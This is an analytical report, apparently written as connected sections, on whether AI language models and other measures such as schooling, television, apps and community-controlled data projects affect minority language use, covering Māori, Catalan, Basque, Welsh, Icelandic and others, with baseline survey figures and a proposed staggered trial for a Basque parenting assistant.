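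He tried a similar approach in Kabulwarnamyo, a Kunwinjku-speaking settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. He had eight residents guide him around the same 18 places and explain them in Kunwinjku, instead of asking for transcriptions. The recordings totalled only 1 hour and 41 minutes, far too little to train a large model. But people who had avoided his earlier projects were eager to take part, and many were glad they didn't have to write, because a new standard spelling had made them afraid of mistakes.

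In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2026) argues that languages are disappearing because of persecution and displacement, which technology can't solve. He says there will never be enough data for robust models of most languages, and that taking data without permission violates Indigenous sovereignty.

Developers answer that leaving languages out is also unjust. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Google researchers, argues that AI can help communities preserve their languages and bring them into global networks that have long excluded them. Meta's translation team suggested that a language's greater visibility online could push local institutions to invest in teaching it. Meta benefits if people believe this prediction, but it is no less plausible than the other hopes about prestige.

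Bird's advice also risks giving young people one more reason to use English if AI works well in English and not at all in Kunwinjku, which is already declining. Bird thinks little would change because people already use English for dealings outside the community. Fishman's critics worried similarly about confining a minority language to the home.

His objection is stronger for Kunwinjku, which has about 2,000 speakers, than for Basque, Welsh or Catalan, which have schools, newspapers and a large demand for written text. National and regional projects mostly include languages like these three. Māori is also a written, official language, and Te Hiku shows that its speakers can want speech recognition and still object to how companies collect data.

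### FLAIR and the Minimum Viable Dataset

First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) is an attempt to put communities in charge from the start. SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) reports that the Indigenous scientists Caroline and Michael Running Wolf are working with the Gwich'in and Kwakwaka'wakw in Canada, the Makah in the United States and the Yawanawá in Brazil. Community members and language experts first design a curriculum. The community then chooses the recordings and text for a dataset, and the team trains a model only after that.

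This order makes sense for languages with few speakers left, because a curriculum is useful even if the AI never works. But the labour is a serious obstacle. A fluent person can take up to 40 hours to transcribe one hour of speech, so 300 hours of speech could take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Caroline Running Wolf says some communities have only five speakers, and their time may be better spent talking to children. Canada's national AI strategy names FLAIR as an example of Indigenous-led work, but the project hasn't yet reported whether its tools help people learn.

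*A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, from the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), presents the Minimum Viable Dataset framework as a way for any language community to assess how well AI represents its language, decide which tools it wants, and work out what data those tools require. A community might choose only to make its language searchable and not to build a chatbot. The framework also covers consent and ownership, but it can't make a company respect either. The coalition is now turning it into a practical toolkit.

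### Does control affect what people speak?

Control could affect language shift through trust. If people trust a project, they may record more speech for it, which would make the tool better and perhaps more popular. This would slow the shift only if some users then spoke the language more with their children.

Some evidence supports the early steps. *Vavanagi* (2026), a paper about a community-run platform for the Hula language in Papua New Guinea, cites research from the Pacific in which community-led documentation produced larger and better datasets than visiting linguists did. Te Hiku's 300 hours in ten days and its correction of the dialect error are consistent with that finding. But neither result had a comparison group, so Te Hiku's success may be due as much to its radio audience and funding as to its licence.

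A state can also produce good tools without this kind of community control. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, by Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, names Māori and Welsh as languages with strong digital tools despite limited data. The Māori tools came from community-led work and the Welsh ones from government support. Welsh speakers, however, elect the government that pays for the Welsh tools, a form of control that Tibetans lack.

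No study has linked control over data to the language parents speak at home. The Māori language nests are a reason for caution, because families helped run them but the share of Māori who could converse in the language later fell. Control could even slow a project, as it did for Guarani Mbya, while children keep learning Portuguese.

Researchers could at least test the role of trust by asking similar groups of speakers to contribute to the same speech tool, one group under a community licence and the other under a company's terms. They could then compare how much each group recorded and how many people were still using the tool a year later. Following families for longer would show whether either arrangement affected how much they spoke the language at home.

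The argument from justice doesn't depend on whether the technology helps the language. Someone who told a story to relatives in 1975 didn't agree to let a company copy their voice, and that would still be true if the copy helped a thousand people learn the language.

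## Has any AI project measurably slowed or hastened shift?

No study seems to have measured how much people speak a minority language, or which language parents speak to their children, before and after an AI tool arrived. Nobody can therefore say whether any AI project has slowed or sped up language shift. The closest research covers only how people use the tools. For example, *Analyzing Information-Seeking Behaviors in a Hakka AI Chatbot* (2025) sorts the questions people asked a Hakka chatbot called TALKA by their purpose and the kind of thinking they involved. It doesn't cover whether those people went on to speak more Hakka.

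One reason is that capable chatbots are new. A teenager who started using ChatGPT at 15 in 2023 will probably not have children until the late 2030s. The main surveys are also infrequent. Catalonia runs its language survey every five years, and Wales counts its Welsh speakers in a census every ten.

That only partly explains the lack of evidence. Couples who had a baby in 2024 were already adults when ChatGPT appeared. Researchers could ask them now which language they speak to their child and which they use with AI, but nobody seems to have done so.

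### A school reform that changed what parents speak

The best evidence that a policy can change the language of the home comes from Catalonia. Its schools taught in Spanish until 1983 and in both Catalan and Spanish from then on, so people born a few years apart had very different schooling. *Linguistic Skills and the Intergenerational Transmission of Language* (Caminal, Cappellari and Di Paolo, 2018) compares native Spanish-speaking parents schooled before the reform with those schooled after it. It uses native Catalan speakers of the same ages to control for other changes over those years.

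Spanish speakers who had bilingual teaching throughout compulsory school rated about one point higher in Catalan on a 10-point scale. Each extra point raised their use of Catalan with their own children by 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, closing 18% of the gap with native Catalan speakers. The result hardly changed when the economists left out couples with different native languages, or people who had come to identify with a language other than their mother tongue. Better Catalan therefore seems to have increased its use with children directly, and not only by leading to marriages with Catalan speakers.

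This counts against Fishman's view that schools do little for the language of the home. But Catalan is easy for a Spanish speaker to learn, has about as many native speakers in Catalonia as Spanish, and helps people find work there. Basque and Irish have fewer of these advantages.

A language model would have to be very good to match the reform. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that raised a parent's Catalan by a tenth of a point would raise their use of it with their children by only 0.04. The reform's effect also appeared only once the pupils had children, and the economists published their estimate 35 years after the reform began.

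### Counting languages online

In *Digital Language Death* (2013), the computational linguist András Kornai predicted that nearly all languages would fail to become established online. He collected data on 8,426 languages, including a few ancient and invented ones, such as their number of speakers, EGIDS level, spellcheckers, web text and Wikipedia size. He picked clear examples of four classes. "Thriving" and "vital" languages had active users online, "heritage" languages such as Sanskrit were there mainly for scholars to read, and "still" languages had almost no presence there. He then trained software on these examples to classify the rest.

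Kornai judged that about 170 languages, or 2%, had become or were becoming languages of everyday digital use. He considered another 140 borderline and over 96% digitally dead. He thought policy could no longer prevent these digital deaths, writing that "the deed is already done".

Kornai found that the best predictor of a language's presence online (its digital class) was its health offline (its EGIDS level). His results can't show that people stop speaking a language because it is missing from the internet. Khanna and Li predict that AI will speed up language loss, but they too measured online presence, not speech.

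Norwegian has two official written forms, and Kornai cites an estimate that seven people use Bokmål for every one who uses Nynorsk. On Norwegian websites he found 1,620 million words of Bokmål and only 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of 62 to 1, which is far higher than the ratio of users. Equal official status clearly hadn't brought Nynorsk into wide use online. But someone who posts in Bokmål may still speak to their children in a western dialect close to Nynorsk. Kornai also had no data on phone messages, where South Tyroleans, for instance, write their dialect.

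One of Kornai's findings probably does apply to language models. Efforts to archive a language made almost no difference to whether people used it online, so training a model on old recordings may not lead anyone to write or speak it either. Kornai also used Wikipedia as an early sign of digital life, ignoring very short articles. This filter moved Volapük, an invented language whose Wikipedia edition consisted almost entirely of machine-made entries, from 37th place to 163rd. The measure is less reliable now because a chatbot can write articles long enough to pass the filter.

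### Icelandic children and English screens

Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir and Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson of the University of Iceland led MoLiCoDiLaCo, a large study of how English on screens affects a smaller language. According to its *Final report* (2020), the project sent an online survey to 5,000 randomly chosen people aged 3 to 98 and interviewed 240 of those who took part.

For the children's part of *Contact without Contact*, Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,500 children aged 3 to 12. They received answers for 724 and tested 106 of these in longer sessions. Parents' estimates of a typical day averaged about 90 minutes of English and 8 hours 40 minutes of Icelandic. English made up about 14% of the total, although for some children it was around half.

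In the longer tests, children with more English in their day knew more English words but no fewer Icelandic ones. In the online survey, children who used phones and tablets more had slightly smaller Icelandic vocabularies, whatever language they used the devices in. Parental education mattered more, and all the factors together explained only about 3% of the differences between children. According to the final report, children with a great deal of English around them also used the Icelandic subjunctive less, and teenagers associated English with entertainment and travel but Icelandic with schoolwork and "correct" language. The project still concluded that the position of Icelandic was strong.

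The study is good evidence that years of English games and videos need not quickly damage a language that children also hear at home, at school and in the street. It is much less reassuring about Hakka or Javanese, which lack that support. It also tested children only once, relied on parents' estimates, and measured what the children knew, not which language they would choose to speak.

Chatbots also differ from the screens of 2018, where the children mostly heard or read English, because using a chatbot involves replying. Sigurjónsdóttir and colleagues think interactive use probably teaches a language better. It might therefore also do more to make English a habit, but that is a guess.

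### Forty years of television

Welsh, Basque and Catalan television channels all began in the early 1980s, and researchers still can't say how much they have helped those languages. Volgger and Röggla (2024) review the research in *The Role of Unique Minority Language Media in Language Maintenance* and find broad agreement that any effect is hard to prove. They also interviewed seven senior people in Basque, Ladin and Upper Sorbian media, who said they worked mainly for existing speakers rather than learners.

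Audience figures can't show whether media change which language people speak, because people choose what to watch. Willis (2024), in *How do Nonspeakers View Minority Language Media?*, cites a 2010 survey in which the Catalan channel TV3 was the favourite of 69.4% of habitual Catalan speakers and only 7.1% of habitual Spanish speakers. TV3 may have encouraged people to speak Catalan, or people who already spoke it may have preferred TV3. Usage figures for a Catalan chatbot will have the same problem.

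Communist Albania allowed a better test. Albanians could not emigrate or move house freely, but signals from an Italian transmitter across the Adriatic reached over 10% of the country. La Fonte's *Foreign media, migration and language*, by Damiano Argan and Anatole Cheysson, describes their comparison of neighbouring municipalities where hills happened to block the signal or let it through. By the end of the regime, when only about 5% of all Albanians spoke Italian, the share of people who spoke it proficiently was seven percentage points higher where the signal arrived.

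Entertainment alone can therefore teach people a language, and a good chatbot in English or Mandarin presumably could too. But learning a dominant language is only one step towards giving up another, and the researchers measured how many people learned Italian, not whether anyone spoke less Albanian at home.

TV3 offers a similar opportunity, since its signal reached some parts of Catalonia before others. Durán (2016) used this difference in timing to estimate the channel's effect on the 1984 regional election, and found that it raised both turnout and the vote for the party that had created it. No study seems to have used the same method to measure effects on language. Comparing Catalonia before and after 1983 would not separate the effect of TV3 from that of bilingual schooling, because both began that year. The same problem applies to language models, which are arriving alongside other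 policies.

### A popular app and an eleven-day campaign

Learning apps are more like chatbots than television is, because people practise with them. *Over 2.3m people using language app to learn Irish* covers roughly the first two years of the Irish course on Duolingo, a free app. About 75% of the course's learners were outside Ireland, according to MultiLingual's *Kudos and Comhghairdeas to Duolingo’s Irish Language Volunteers*. That leaves roughly 575,000 in Ireland, nearly eight times the number of people who spoke Irish daily outside education in 2016.

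The number of daily Irish speakers was slightly lower in the 2022 census than in 2016. Duolingo may have kept the number from falling further, but it didn't turn most of its users into daily speakers. Many people who sign up for a course stop after a few lessons, and those who persist may know nobody to talk to. No study seems to have followed Irish or Welsh learners to see whether they spoke the language more after using an app. A chatbot can hold a freer conversation than Duolingo could in 2016, but its users will still need other speakers to talk to.

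Participants' language use was measured before and after Euskaraldia, a campaign first held across the Basque Country in 2018. Volunteers wore one of two badges for eleven days. One meant that the wearer would speak Basque to anyone who understood it, and the other that the wearer was happy to be spoken to in Basque. Argia's *Euskaraldia I emaitzen azterketa lana aurkeztu dute* (2019) reports that participants' use of Basque rose from 66.5% before the campaign to 72.1% three months after it. Less fluent speakers changed the most.

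There was no comparison group, and people who volunteer for such a campaign are not typical. Still, the result fits Uriarte and Sperlich's explanation of why bilingual strangers speak Spanish to each other, since each can see from the other's badge that they know Basque. It also shows that a project's organizers can survey people about their language use before it starts and a few months later, as developers of Basque and Catalan models could have done.

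### The figures to beat

Surveys from just before good chatbots became common will serve as the baselines for measuring any effect. The table gives the main ones.

| Measure | Earlier figures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Catalonia: Catalan is the person's habitual language | 46% (2003), 36.1% (2018) | 32.6% (2023) |
| Catalonia: speakers who keep to Catalan when answered in Spanish | | 13% (2023) |
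| All Basque territories: street conversations in Basque | 13.7% (2006), 12.6% (2016) | 12.6% (2021) |
| Basque Autonomous Community: people who use Basque with children at least as much as Spanish | | 24.0% (2021) |
| Wales: people who can speak Welsh | 20.8% (2001), 19.0% (2011) | 17.8% (2021) |

Diari Catalunya's *Catalonia loses habitual Catalan speakers according to the latest Linguistic Usage Survey* shows that Catalan had the steepest fall in habitual speakers, over the five years to 2023. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the fall, since 80.4% of people say they can speak the language, according to Valls's *Catalonia*. Ara's *Only 13% of Catalan speakers maintain Catalan* (2025) reports that 70% of those who can speak Catalan switch when someone answers them in Spanish. Even among habitual speakers, only 25% keep to Catalan. But the 13% of all Catalan speakers who do so number 722,000,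 about 100,000 more than five years earlier.

The figure for Basque use with children matters most for transmission. Eustat puts it at 41.3% in the province of Gipuzkoa and 9.5% in Araba, so an average for the whole region could hide opposite changes in the two. The street survey is the most objective of these measures, but its observers can't hear what parents say at home.

The Welsh census counts people who can speak Welsh but doesn't measure how often they speak it. In the surveys that Uriarte and Sperlich used, the share of the population that spoke Welsh daily stayed at 13% between about 2005 and 2014, although the share that could speak it had fallen.

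Researchers also need to ask the same question each time. In Ireland, daily use of Irish appeared to fall from about 9% in 2002 to 2% in 2006 because the 2006 census began to ask separately about Irish spoken outside education, which removed most schoolchildren from the daily figure. In Wales, a household survey from around the time of the 2021 census estimated that there were nearly 900,000 Welsh speakers, while the census counted 538,300. Both differences are far larger than any effect a chatbot is likely to have.

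### Why a falling figure doesn't prove failure

A language's share of speakers can fall without anyone giving it up. If 3,610 people in a town of 10,000 mainly spoke Catalan and 1,070 people who didn't speak it moved in, the share would fall from 36.1% to 32.6%, even if every Catalan speaker carried on as before. Catalonia's official figures show the same fall. Its population hasn't grown that fast, so immigration can't explain the whole fall, but it must explain part of it. Ara reports that half of the people who can't speak Catalan were born abroad.

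Even a fall caused by parents changing languages might have been larger without the project. Suppose the share of parents speaking the minority language to their children falls from 40% to 37% in valleys that have a new model, and from 40% to 35% in similar valleys that don't. The model would seem to have reduced the fall by two percentage points. If the share had instead risen to 42% with the model and 45% without it, the model would seem to have reduced the rise by three points.

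For the same reason, a rise wouldn't prove that a project had succeeded. Governments that fund a model usually also fund schools and broadcasting, which may have caused the rise.

### A trial that could detect an effect

The Basque Government could test a talking assistant for parents by releasing it in stages. It would first pair towns that are similar in size, schools and share of Basque speakers. A lottery would decide which town in each pair got the assistant now and which got it three years later. Researchers would survey parents of small children in all the towns before the first release and again just before the second. Some towns would probably have to wait even without a study, because a government can rarely train staff and equip nurseries everywhere at once.

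People in every town can use a model on the internet, so the government would have to stagger the support around it across towns, such as free subscriptions, tablets set to Basque by default and sessions where nursery staff show parents how to use it. Parents in the other towns could still use ordinary chatbots in Basque, so the trial would measure what the project added to the AI that people already had, which is what its funders need to know.

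The survey should ask parents which language they spoke to each child yesterday at breakfast, in the bath and at bedtime. If asked only "Do you speak Basque at home?", they can easily answer with what they intend to do instead of what they do. Parents who have just received a free Basque assistant might also exaggerate, so some families could agree to wear small recorders for a day as a check. The comparison must include everyone surveyed in each town, not just people who used the assistant, because keen Basque speakers are more likely to try it.

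Suppose 30% of parents mainly speak Basque to their children and the project raises this to 32%. Researchers normally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists (the significance level). The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.32, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2176) / 0.0004, or about 8,400. Larger effects need far fewer people:

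| Rise from 30% to | Parents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 32% | about 8,400 |
| 35% | about 1,400 |
| 40% | about 350 |

Even a two-point rise would be a good result. If one family in five used the assistant, the share speaking Basque to their children would have to rise by ten points in those families to raise the town's average by two.

The formula holds only if each parent's answer is independent of the others, but parents in the same town tend to resemble each other. With 100 parents per town and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the trial would need about three times as many people, or 25,000 in each group. That would take 500 towns in total, about twice as many municipalities as the Basque Autonomous Community has. If the same parents were surveyed both times, and their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, the number would fall by roughly two-thirds, to about 9,000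 parents in 90 towns per group.

Such a trial is possible for Basque, Catalan or Welsh, but not for the smallest languages. Even by the simple calculation, it would need 16,800 people in total, and only about 20,500 people in South Tyrol, including children, declared themselves Ladin in 2011. For Ladin, researchers could follow a few dozen families and learn how a tool fits into their lives, but they would detect only very large effects.

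### What else the money could buy

A language model can cost much less than a television channel. The Welsh channel S4C has received about £89 million a year from the television licence fee since 2022, or around £244,000 a day. Votee spent less than one day's worth of that funding on training its Cantonese model, and Latam-GPT's budget was less than two days' worth. The €37.4 million budget of OpenEuroLLM, the EU project, would fund S4C for a little over four months. Willis notes the argument that television is so expensive that a minority usually needs some political autonomy before it can have a channel. A small team can adapt a language model without that autonomy.

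These model budgets, though, don't include the decades of public spending that produced the text, or the cost of running and updating a model that people use every day.

There seems to be no good published figure for how much more an immersion place costs than an ordinary school place. If the difference were €500 a year, OpenEuroLLM's budget would cover it for nearly 7,500 children for ten years. In Wales, however, money alone couldn't create places quickly, because too few teachers speak Welsh. The case for schools rests more on evidence than on price. Caminal and colleagues showed that bilingual schooling changed which language some parents speak to their children, while nobody has shown that a language model does this.

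The budgets for national sovereign models are mostly separate from those for such proven measures, which is the usual reply to critics who worry that the models take money from them. Taiwan's science council pays for TAIDE, and Singapore's National Research Foundation pays for SEA-LION. If either cancelled its model, the money would probably go to other research rather than to nurseries for Hakka or Malay speakers.

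The reply is weaker for a regional government or a community, where the same department may pay for both software and evening classes. It also leaves out fluent speakers' time, which can be scarcer than money in the smallest communities.
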